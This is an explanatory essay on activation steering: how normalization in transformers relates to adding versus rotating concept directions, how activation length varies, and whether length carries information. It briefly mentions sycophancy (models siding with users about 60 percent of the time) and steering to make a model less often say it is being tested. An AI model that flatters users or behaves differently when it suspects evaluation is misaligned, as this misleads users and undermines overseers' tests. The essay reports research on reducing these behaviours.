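# Normalization, spherical geometry and rotation-based activation steering

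## What is activation steering, and where does normalization enter?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations while it runs. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model holds at a given layer for one token (a word or a piece of one). The experimenter picks a layer and alters the activations there before the next layer receives them, leaving the model's weights and the prompt unchanged. The alteration is usually to add a vector that represents a concept, such as positive sentiment, which tends to shift the text toward that concept.

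Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a modern transformer rescales each activation to a standard length just before a layer uses it, a step called normalization. The layer therefore receives the activation's direction but not its original length. Some researchers conclude that steering should rotate activations at a fixed length instead of adding vectors to them. Whether this follows depends on exactly where the rescaling happens.

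### One token's path through the model

A transformer first looks up each token in a table to get a vector, the token's embedding, which has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer then adds something to this vector. Each token has its own running sum, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because layers pass information to later layers by adding to it and the stream does no processing itself.

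A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each token separately. If h is the token's current activation, one layer does the following:

1. It makes a normalized copy of h. Attention reads this copy, together with the normalized copies for earlier tokens, and produces a new vector of the same size.
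2. It adds that new vector to h itself, not to the copy.
3. It makes a normalized copy of the sum, which the MLP reads to produce another vector.
4. It adds this vector too, and passes the total to the next layer.

In symbols:

h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h_mid + MLP(Norm(h_mid))

After the last layer, the model normalizes once more, turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

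Norm here is either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Both rescale the activation to a fixed length and then multiply each entry by a learned number called the gain. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use RMSNorm (Vu and Nguyen, 2025, *Angular Steering*). The arrangement above is called "pre-norm" because the rescaling comes before each part of the layer. Early transformers normalized the output of each part instead (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each part.

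The sum matters for steering because it persists. A vector added at layer 15 is still in the residual stream at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it, and every layer that reads it normalizes the stream first. Researchers who favour rotation make this normalization central to their analysis, whereas Elhage and colleagues left it out of theirs for simplicity.

### Concept directions

To steer toward a concept one needs a vector for it, and the standard recipe is the difference of means. Sentiment makes a harmless example. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, wrote short film reviews from a template, some with positive adjectives and verbs ("incredible", "enjoyed") and some with negative ones ("horrible", "hated"). They recorded the activation at the adjective in each review, averaged the positive ones, averaged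 the negative ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Whatever the two groups share, such as the topic and the grammar, largely cancels. Dividing the difference by its own length gives a vector of length one, the concept direction s:

s = (mean of positive − mean of negative) / (length of that difference)

Suppose activations had only two entries, so each could be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a sheet of paper. Let s point due east with length 1, and let h end at (3, 4), three steps east and four north. By Pythagoras, h has length 5. The part of h that lies along s is 3; this is the dot product, s·h. Dividing it by the length of h gives 3/5 = 0.6, the cosine of the roughly 53-degree angle between the arrows. A cosine of 1 means two arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026),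 in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, use this cosine as an activation's concept score. Doubling h to (6, 8) leaves the score at 0.6.

A concept direction can summarize an average difference very well while missing most of what separates any two particular texts. Tigges and colleagues found the sentiment direction in five ways, which agreed strongly in the first layer of GPT-2 small. There, the difference of means had cosines of 0.83 to 0.99 with the other four directions, against 0.005 with a random direction. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, described the same invented events in positive and negative versions, in several tones and for several audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average positive–negative difference on new events lined up closely with the shared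 direction (median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98). For an individual pair of texts, though, removing that direction left 83 to 91 percent of the difference's length, and part of what remained tracked tone and audience.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Activation addition is the simplest edit:

h′ = h + αs

The number α is the strength coefficient. A positive α pushes h toward the concept, and a negative α pushes it away. In the drawing, α = 2 moves the tip of h from (3, 4) to (5, 4), which changes both the angle and the length of h.

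Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran the model on a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added a multiple of the result while the model continued another prompt. In one hand-picked example, the steered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Later researchers mostly average over many pairs, a variant called contrastive activation addition (CAA).

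The other basic edit is directional ablation, which removes the part of h that lies along s and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − (s·h)s

In the drawing, this moves (3, 4) to (0, 4), which is at right angles to s and has a concept score of zero. Ablation requires no coefficient. It is also a good test of whether a model uses a direction. Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that the model Pythia-2.8b classified perfectly and ablated a sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell to 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ablating random directions changed their measures by less than 1 percent.

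Researchers also steer for reasons other than testing hypotheses. They can adjust α continuously, whereas a prompt either contains a word or doesn't, as Turner and colleagues observe. Computing the vector requires a few runs of the model and no training, so it takes far less compute than fine-tuning. Steering does require access to the model's internals, which developers have but commercial interfaces generally don't provide. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, which made it say less often that it was probably being tested.

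Steering has recently been used to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) added ready-made vectors for roles such as "Skeptic" and "Judge" to two models. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B sided with the user 59.7 percent of the time. The Skeptic vector lowered that rate by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than a CAA vector built for the purpose.

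### The trouble with the coefficient

Steering can degrade a model's output, and the usual measure of this is perplexity, which expresses how unexpected a text is to a language model. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but text that keeps repeating one phrase can also have low perplexity because it is easy to predict.

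Researchers use perplexity in two ways, and the results are not interchangeable. Turner and colleagues used a separate model to measure the perplexity of the text that the steered model wrote. In their test, which required Llama 3 8B to continue negative film reviews positively, steering raised the success rate from 42 to 67 percent and the perplexity from 6.1 to 15.2. Aparin and Gaintseva instead measured the steered model's own perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia passages and divided it by the unsteered model's, so a ratio of 1 means no damage.

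The complaint that led to rotation, as You, Deng and Chen (2026) put it in *Spherical Steering*, is that small offsets do nothing and large ones disrupt the text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out why, first in a simplified model and then in eleven real ones. As the steering strength α grows, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and falls again, and tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. At intermediate values of α, which they call a sweet spot, the concept's words have become more likely but the predictions have not yet collapsed onto a handful of tokens. The position of the sweet spot varies with the prompt. They prove that far beyond it, a transformer's predictions stop depending on the prompt, because the added vector swamps everything else in the sum and the last normalization rescales the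 result to a standard length. At α = 200, steering toward joy put words like "happiness" and "laughter" among the likeliest next tokens.

The right value of α also changes with the layer and the model. Activations get longer as each layer adds to the residual stream, and Vu and Nguyen describe this growth as exponential. A steering vector of length 10 is half as long as an activation of length 20, but a twentieth as long as one of length 200. Kelkar and colleagues scaled all their vectors to length one before adding them, which makes their coefficients comparable across models, and still settled on 2,000 for the Skeptic vector in Gemma 2 27B and 200 in Qwen 3 32B. They attribute the difference to Qwen's shorter activations. At 500, the weakest setting they tried on Gemma, one of the role vectors made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth" in a loop.

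Comparing coefficients across papers takes more care, because some researchers add the raw difference of means and others scale it first, so α = 1 can mean steering vectors of very different sizes. Even within a single study, the coefficient may need to be tuned for each setting. In *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a search for the best coefficient for three ways of finding a direction selected 20 for most models and 2 for Gemma-7B. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), the coefficient had to vary with the country whose survey answers the model was supposed to match. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) uses a typical tuning procedure, which tries whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at two candidate layers, then moves in steps of 0.1 around the best, and keeps the setting that expresses the trait most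 strongly with a coherence score of at least 75. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that take images as well as text, uses a separate coefficient for each model, dataset and way of building the vector.

Turner and colleagues also had to search for a layer and a coefficient, but they reported that good settings were stable in practice and did not need a new search for every use. Their experiments used older and mostly smaller models than the ones above, so their results may not conflict with the difficulty described there.

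### From adding to turning

On the sheet of paper, all arrows of length 5 end on a circle of radius 5. Turning h toward s without changing its length slides its tip along that circle, from (3, 4) toward (5, 0), tracing an arc. With three entries per activation, the circle becomes the surface of a sphere. With thousands, it becomes a hypersphere, the set of all points at one fixed distance from the centre. The shortest path between two points that stays on the surface is a great-circle arc, or geodesic, like the route of a long-haul flight. The arc from h toward s stays in the flat plane that contains both arrows, so the drawing on paper remains accurate however many dimensions the model has.

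Vu and Nguyen, and later You and colleagues, propose rotating the activation toward the concept direction while keeping its length fixed. The strength setting then controls the angle of rotation rather than the size of an added vector. Both groups argue for controlling direction because later layers normalize their inputs.

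## Do transformer activations lie near a sphere?

Normalization, by definition, places a copy of each activation on a sphere. Steering edits the original activation in the residual stream, where nothing fixes its length, so researchers have had to measure whether these activations also lie near a sphere. Their results depend on the layer, the model and, most of all, which tokens they include.

### The geometry of RMSNorm and LayerNorm

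Write d for the number of entries in an activation x, and ‖x‖ for its length. RMSNorm divides x by the root mean square of its entries, that is, the square root of their average square. The length is the square root of their summed squares, so the root mean square equals ‖x‖/√d. Dividing by it gives

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x/‖x‖

which is how Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the operation, leaving out the gain. Since x/‖x‖ always has length 1, the result always has length √d. Only the zero vector, which has no direction, is an exception. In Llama 3 8B, where d is 4,096, the length before the gain is 64 for every token at every layer.

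LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the entries first. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, showed what this does geometrically. After the subtraction the entries sum to zero, which means that the vector is at right angles to the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). Subtracting the mean is therefore a projection. It removes the part of x along the all-ones vector, just as directional ablation removes the part along a concept direction. LayerNorm then divides by the standard deviation, which is the length of the remaining vector divided by √d. With **1** for the all-ones vector,

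LayerNorm(x) = √d · (x − μ**1**)/‖x − μ**1**‖

This also has length √d, unless all the entries of x are equal and nothing remains after the subtraction.

For x = (3, 1, −1, 1), the mean is 1, so LayerNorm first subtracts 1 from each entry to get (2, 0, −2, 0). It then divides by the standard deviation, √2 ≈ 1.41, to get (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). For RMSNorm, the squares 9, 1, 1 and 1 average 3, so it divides x by √3 to get (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). Both results have length 2, the square root of the number of dimensions. Doubling x changes neither result. Adding 5 to every entry of the original x doesn't change the LayerNorm result, because subtracting the mean removes the shift, but it changes the RMSNorm result to (1.30, 0.97, 0.65, 0.97).

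The RMSNorm sphere has a surface of d − 1 dimensions. The LayerNorm sphere has a surface of d − 2 dimensions because it lies within the hyperplane of zero-mean vectors, which has d − 1 dimensions. For example, when d = 3, the RMSNorm sphere is an ordinary sphere with a two-dimensional surface, and the LayerNorm sphere is a circle on that surface.

In practice, the difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm is small. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between each activation and the all-ones vector. In six of the models the average angle was between 88.7 and 90.1 degrees, so the mean of an activation's components was already close to zero. In GPT-2 XL the average was 101.5 degrees, but even at that angle, removing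 the all-ones component shortens an activation by only about 2 percent.

Putting every vector at the same distance from the centre makes it possible for any token to receive the most attention. An attention head compares a query vector with each token's key vector, and tokens with larger dot products get more attention. If one key lies inside the region that the others enclose, no query can give it the highest score. Points on a sphere never lie inside the region enclosed by other points on it. Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with only eight entries per activation. With the rescaling step, every key could get the highest score, but without it 32 to 51 percent of keys, depending on the layer, could not. They expect the benefit to be smaller in large models, because interior points are rarer in high dimensions.

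### The gain turns the sphere into an ellipsoid

Both operations then multiply each entry by its learned gain. Suppose the gain is (2, 1, 1, 1). The RMSNorm result above becomes (3.46, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58), which has length 3.61, while another point on the same sphere, (0, 2, 0, 0), keeps its length of 2. The gain has stretched the sphere along the first coordinate into an ellipsoid. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) works out the full shape for LayerNorm, where the gain also tilts the hyperplane that contains the sphere. In many models, LayerNorm then adds a learned bias, which shifts the whole ellipsoid away from the origin.

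The gain makes length vary again, but the new length depends only on the direction of the original activation, so doubling an activation does not change the result. Gupta and colleagues point out that the gain and bias cannot restore the original lengths, which differed between tokens, because the gain and bias are the same for every token.

The gain also changes the vector's direction, by about 14 degrees in the four-entry example. Gupta and colleagues compared activations before and after normalization, including the gain, and found average turns of 20 to 25 degrees in Llama 3 8B and 49 to 53 degrees in GPT-Neo 1.3B. Unequal gains do not preserve angles, so turning an activation by 30 degrees in the residual stream doesn't in general turn the layer's input by exactly 30 degrees.

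All of this is consistent with the sphere, because the ellipsoid depends partly on which step we assign the gain to. After normalization, the model multiplies by a weight matrix. Sun and colleagues fold the gain into that matrix, which leaves the model's computation unchanged and makes the normalized copy exactly spherical again. A bias can move into the following step in the same way.

To avoid dividing by zero, software adds a tiny constant ε under the square root, 0.00001 by default in the common library PyTorch. Riechers shows that this leaves points slightly inside the sphere's surface. An activation with 4,096 entries and a length of 12 ends up about 0.01 percent short of the surface, and one with a length of 0.5 about 7 percent short. The claim that a layer receives no information about length is therefore an approximation, though a very good one unless activations are very short.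 *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) accordingly describes the next computation in a pre-norm model as depending on direction "far more than" on scale.

### The residual stream gets longer with depth

Because layers add to the activation itself, its length can change. How fast it should grow depends on how closely the layers' contributions align in direction. Suppose there are L independent contributions, each with length 1 and no preferred direction. The squared length of their sum is L, the total of their squared lengths, plus cross terms that average to zero. The expected length is therefore about √L, or about 8 for 64 contributions.

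*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this argument to explain why real growth is faster. To overwrite what the stream already holds, a later layer has to write something of comparable size, about √L rather than 1, which makes the stream longer still. The length also grows faster when contributions point the same way. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), this can happen early in training and make the length grow almost in proportion to the number of layers. If every output is a fixed fraction of the current length, growth is exponential.

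In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found this pattern in most of the models they examined. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grew by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. To cause this growth, each layer would have to add a vector about 4.5 percent as long as the residual stream if it pointed in the same direction, or about 30 percent as long if it were at right angles.

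They also asked why later layers produce larger outputs when every layer receives inputs of standard size. When they fed random vectors of that size into the MLPs, the outputs still grew from layer to layer, and in layers 30 to 43 they grew at the observed rate. The attention weights grew at a similar pace. Much of the growth is therefore built into the weights. They favour the explanation that training produces this growth because a layer cannot easily erase old information. To cancel a vector exactly, the layer would have to write its negative at the right size, but normalization removes the size from the layer's input. It is easier to make new information slightly larger than the old. For this reason they had expected the length always to grow, and were surprised that it fell in places in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

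*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves an upper bound on the average size of the entries in a pre-norm model's final activations. The bound rises exponentially with the number of layers, so it allows for growth as fast as that measured above. It doesn't show that any given model grows exponentially, but the measurements suggest that many do over long stretches.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) describes the growth of activation norms with depth as well known and lists several designs that limit it. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) remove it altogether in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*. Their models, like the earlier GeoNorm design, use each layer's output to rotate the activation rather than adding the output to it. They discard the part of the output parallel to the activation and turn the activation toward the rest, keeping its length constant, so the residual stream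 stays on a sphere by construction. Small GPT-style models built this way reached lower validation losses than ordinary pre-norm models at 24 and 36 layers. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that researchers usually steer have no such constraint.

### How much does length vary within one layer?

Activations get longer with depth, so no single radius fits the whole model, but each layer could still have its own. The usual test is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the activations' lengths divided by their mean. If a layer's activations have a mean length of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the coefficient is 8 percent. It would be zero if they all lay exactly on one sphere centered at the origin.

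Aparin and Gaintseva measured how close activations lie to a sphere in seven models, using ten collections of text that included web pages, news, stories, scientific papers and computer code. The figures below are averages over the ten collections at 75 percent of each model's depth, which is layer 24 in Llama 3.1 8B. They cover the final token of each prompt, all prompt tokens, and the tokens the model then generated.

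| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

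In the six Llama and Qwen models, activations at the last prompt token lie reasonably close to a shared radius. High dimension alone would produce some of this closeness. If the 4,096 entries of a vector were independent draws from one bell curve, its length would vary by only about 1.1 percent, because large and small entries average out. The lengths of real activations vary several times more than that.

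The last-token figure also varies with the kind of text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it ranges from 5.2 percent on biomedical questions to 13.2 percent on news articles. In Gemma 2 9B, it ranges from 17 percent on the biomedical questions to 88 percent on scientific papers.

Generated tokens matter most for steering, since Aparin and Gaintseva, like many others, edit activations while the model generates text. In the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the activation lengths of these tokens vary by 11 to 16 percent, and the average length at a given layer hardly changes as the text gets longer. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, the variation is 89.6 percent when the model generates text freely. The same model's last-token figure is only 8.8 percent, so the variation for one kind of token does not reliably predict the variation for another.

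Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, ran an independent check on eight models. They recorded activations at the last token of 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After the first three layers, the coefficient was at most 8.5 percent in their four main models and at most 14.6 percent across all eight. This agrees well with the Llama and Qwen figures above. They used only final tokens from one dataset, so their results don't cover whole prompts or generated text.

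Gemma's results are harder to interpret. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that its large variation comes from its extra normalization of each part's output. Gemma 2 9B varied by 51 percent on TruthfulQA alone, but Gemma 2 2B varied by only 5 to 13 percent in the later layers that Dalili and colleagues measured, so the models' shared architecture cannot be the whole explanation. The two groups used models of different sizes, and one ended its texts after the prompt while the other ended them after an answer. Either difference could contribute, but neither group tested them separately.

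### First-token outliers

A single outlier can make the standard deviation nearly five times the mean, as in the figures for all prompt tokens, even though lengths cannot be negative. Suppose that 99 tokens of a prompt have activations of length 1 and the remaining token has one of length 100. The mean is 1.99 and the standard deviation is 9.85, so the coefficient of variation is 495 percent. Aparin and Gaintseva trace much of the pooled variation to the start of the prompt, especially the first token. After the first few positions, the variation settles at a lower level.

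Other researchers call these outliers massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks one through Qwen3 4B. Before layer 7, the first token's activation is about as long as the other tokens'. At layer 7 it jumps to hundreds or even thousands of times their length, and it stays nearly constant through the middle layers.

The cause is the token's position, not its meaning. Sun and colleagues placed every item in the vocabulary of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text, and in each model more than 98 percent of them became outliers. The same items rarely did so at later positions. Their account of the mechanism runs as follows:

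1. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own normalized activation, whatever text follows.
2. That function moves the activation toward one particular direction.
3. An early MLP strongly amplifies inputs along this direction and writes enormous values into a handful of entries.
4. Later layers add far smaller amounts, so the enormous values persist in the residual stream until the last few layers write opposite values and cancel them.

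In Qwen 2.5 7B, the large values appear in layers 4 and 5 of 28 and disappear in layers 27 and 28. Aparin and Gaintseva measured at layer 21, well within that range, and found their highest pooled figure in the instruction-tuned version of this model.

Punctuation marks and line breaks sometimes become outliers in a similar way, so leaving out the first token does not always remove every outlier. Once the large values appear, the outlier activations all point in almost the same direction, with cosines close to 1. Normalization therefore turns them into nearly the same vector, which retains little information about the individual token. According to Sun and colleagues, this gives attention heads a stable default position for attention they don't need elsewhere.

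Normalization brings the extreme lengths much closer to the average. In the Wikipedia test by Gupta and colleagues, activations in Llama 3 8B had an average length of 12 and a maximum of 549. After the normalization that precedes attention, the average was 29 and the maximum 46. The gain brings the average well below 64 and accounts for nearly all of the remaining variation.

Outliers this large come from the architecture and aren't needed for good predictions. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch twice, once with ordinary pre-norm layers and once with an extra RMSNorm on the output of each part. The extra RMSNorm cut the largest single entry from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. Gemma 2 normalizes its outputs in the same way, which may be why its figure for all prompt tokens is only about twice its last-token figure, compared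 with 14 to 67 times in the other six models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's activation in GPT-2 is normally close to ten times as long as the others, but that the lengths are much more even in versions of the model without LayerNorm.

### A radius for each token

Before the gain is applied, the normalized copy lies exactly on a sphere, apart from the effect of ε. A single radius is a fair approximation for the residual stream only within one layer, and only for some tokens and models. The approximation works for the last prompt token in the Llama and Qwen models, and somewhat less well for the text that their instruction-tuned versions generate. It fails for whole prompts and for Gemma 2 9B.

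Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that fixed-length steering should keep each token's own radius rather than force all tokens onto a common one. The choice would make little difference for a typical generated token in Llama or Qwen, but rescaling the first token's activation to the typical length at its layer could shrink it a hundredfold or more. Dalili and colleagues work on a sphere of radius 1 for convenience, then restore the activation's original length.

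Defined this way, rotation does not require activations to have similar lengths. In the two-entry drawing, (3, 4) moves along a circle of radius 5, and another token's activation at (30, 40) along a circle of radius 50. Any nonzero vector lies on some sphere around the centre, so the amount of variation in length, low in Llama and Qwen and high in Gemma, is not in itself evidence for or against rotating. The argument from normalization is stronger, but it depends on the assumption that length has no other way to affect the output.

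## If normalization discards length, can length still matter?

Changing an activation's length can still affect the output, because each layer adds its result to the original activation, whose length determines how much difference the addition makes. This is true even if direction, rather than length, represents concepts. Vu and Nguyen take normalization as a sign that it does, and probing experiments support this for the concepts tested so far.

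### Reading concepts from direction and from length

Aparin and Gaintseva used linear probes to test whether an activation's length holds information about a concept. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of its input by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. They trained one probe on raw activations h, one on the same activations rescaled to length one, h/‖h‖, and one on the length ‖h‖ alone. If length held such information, removing it should lower the accuracy, and the length-only probe should do better than guessing.

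They used seven models and four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for positive or negative film reviews, and CivilComments for toxic or non-toxic comments. These are the accuracies for two of the models:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: raw | Unit length | Length only | Gemma 2 9B Instruct: raw | Unit length | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% |
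| SST-2 | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |
| CivilComments | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% |

The raw and unit-length probes differ by at most 0.9 percentage points across all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The length-only probes score between 45.2 and 57.9 percent, while guessing scores about 50. Gemma is a useful test because its activation lengths vary so much, but that variation did not help the probe. Its TruthfulQA result is weak evidence, though, because even the raw probe barely beats guessing there.

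The four datasets cover only three concepts, and a linear probe on length can only find a rule with a single cut-off, such as "positive reviews have longer activations". A probe also measures what an outside classifier can extract from one layer. The model may not use that information, and a quantity that doesn't help predict a concept can still affect later computation.

Length does carry some information about other properties. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) trained similar probes to identify a word's part of speech in the small model Pythia 410M. Direction alone gave 81.6 percent accuracy, compared with 82.3 percent for the full activation. Length alone gave 29.7 percent, above the 16.7 percent expected from guessing.

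Length may also track reasoning. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared activation length with the strength of "reasoning features", directions that are more active when a model writes out its reasoning than when it answers directly. The rank correlations across layers were 0.84 to 0.88 in three Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B. Much of that could come from depth, since both quantities rise toward the final layers. A comparison within layer 34 of Qwen3 8B avoids this problem, and activations there were consistently longer when the model reasoned step by step. Neither finding shows that length causes better reasoning, but both are evidence against treating it as noise.

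### How length resists later updates

The pre-norm equations determine how length affects later layers. The derivation below ignores the tiny constant ε and rounding error.

Suppose we multiply an activation h by a positive number β. Normalization removes the factor, so Norm(βh) = Norm(h). The attention or MLP block that follows receives the same input and produces the same update u. The model then adds u to the unnormalized activation, giving βh + u instead of h + u. These two sums usually point in different directions, and the difference remains after the next normalization.

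Take an update of length 5 at right angles to the activation. The sum is the long side of a right-angled triangle, so the angle θ through which the activation turns satisfies

tan θ = ‖u‖/‖h‖

An activation of length 10 turns by 26.6 degrees. One of length 12 turns by 22.6 degrees, and one of length 20 by only 14.0 degrees. The update is identical each time, but it has less effect on the direction of a longer activation. If the update also has a component a along h, the formula becomes

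tan θ = ‖u⊥‖/(‖h‖ + a)

where u⊥ is the part at right angles to h and the denominator is positive. A component along h doesn't turn the activation by itself, but it changes how far the perpendicular part can turn it.

The same reasoning applies at every later layer. Since βh + u has the same direction as h + u/β, lengthening one token's activation h by a factor β is equivalent to dividing every later update u to that token by β. A 20 percent increase in length, for example, scales each later update to 83 percent of its strength. The later layers then receive different inputs than they would have without the change, so the updates they compute can also differ.

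At a very large β, later layers can hardly turn the activation, so the final prediction depends mostly on its direction at the edited layer. If β is very small, the first update can largely determine the activation's new direction. For example, an update of length 5 turns an activation of length 1 by 78.7 degrees. Changing the length after the last layer has no effect on the prediction because no more updates follow.

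The same relationship appears in theoretical work on transformers. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) shows that a small change to an activation affects its normalized copy only through the part of the change perpendicular to the activation, divided by the activation's root mean square. The paper applies this formula to changes made during training, but the formula also holds for small layer updates. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge et al., 2025) models tokens as particles moving on a sphere as they pass through the layers. In its simplified transformer, which has attention but no MLPs, a pre-norm token's direction changes at a speed inversely proportional to the token's length.

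This helps explain why deep layers sometimes contribute little, a problem known as the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) attributes it to growth in the residual stream, which pushes deep layers toward leaving their input unchanged. Later layers partly compensate by writing larger updates, but a layer cannot enlarge its update when steering makes an activation unusually long.

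The first-token outliers are a natural example. An update of length 5 would turn an activation of length 1,000 by 0.3 degrees. Shi and colleagues found that the outlier in Qwen3 4B keeps nearly the same direction from layer to layer.

These outliers also receive a large share of attention, but their length cannot directly attract it, because attention compares normalized copies. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length in Llama 2 7B. They amplified the deviation of the attention output for the token at index 10 from the average output, which generally changes both its direction and its length. The token began to attract attention as the first token does. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor, which changes only its length, did not produce this effect. This supports the point only indirectly, because they scaled one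 attention output rather than the full residual activation.

### Changing direction and length separately

Vardhan and Teja tested direction and length separately by altering every token's activation in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia 410M, a 24-layer model that uses LayerNorm. One perturbation turned the activation toward a random perpendicular direction at fixed length. The other randomly lengthened or shortened the activation without changing its direction.

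To compare turns and changes in length fairly, the experiment matched the distance δ between the original activation and the altered one. For an activation of length 20, δ = 1 means either a turn of 2.9 degrees or a 5 percent change in length, and δ = 5 means a turn of 14.4 degrees or a 25 percent change. Each perturbation acted at all eight layers, so the effects could build up.

At δ = 1, turning raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by about 44 percent and rescaling by about 1 percent. At δ = 5, turning multiplied perplexity by about 43, while rescaling roughly doubled it. The model was clearly more sensitive to direction, but the doubling shows that length also affected its predictions. Because the turns were random, the figures do not measure how much a turn of the same size toward a chosen concept would raise perplexity.

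A second experiment gives some support to the derivation. During a perturbed run at δ = 5, Vardhan and Teja replaced the LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15 with those from an unperturbed run. This removed 29.9 percent of the increase in log perplexity caused by rescaling. With clean inputs, those layers should write the same updates as in the unperturbed run. The remaining 70 percent would then have to come from adding normal updates to activations of the wrong length, which is the mechanism the derivation predicts.

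The result reversed on a grammar test. The model had to prefer sentences with correct subject–verb agreement, such as "the dogs run", over incorrect ones, and its normal accuracy was 89.5 percent. At δ = 5, rescaling reduced accuracy to 69.1 percent, while turning reduced it only to 87.9 percent. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the model uses length to represent how deeply a word sits in the sentence's grammatical structure. They found a correlation of 0.142 between the two, which corresponds to about 2 percent of the variation and is a weak explanation for such a large drop. The test also used only 200 sentence pairs and one type of grammatical error.

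Their results from other models are mixed. In OPT 1.3B, which uses LayerNorm, turning damaged prediction much more than rescaling did, as before. In TinyLlama 1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as turning at small δ. They suspect that the type of normalization explains the difference. But RMSNorm and LayerNorm both discard length, so the geometry alone doesn't explain the reversal.

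The choice of δ may be part of the answer. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models represent arithmetic, found that average activation lengths in its GPT-J and Pythia models were 4.8 to 20.1 times those in its Llama model. If TinyLlama's activations are similarly short, a δ that is small for Pythia could be most of a TinyLlama activation's length. Shortening the activation by that amount would nearly erase it, while moving it the same distance along the sphere would turn it by less than 60 degrees. This possibility is a reason to set δ as a fraction of each activation's length when comparing models.

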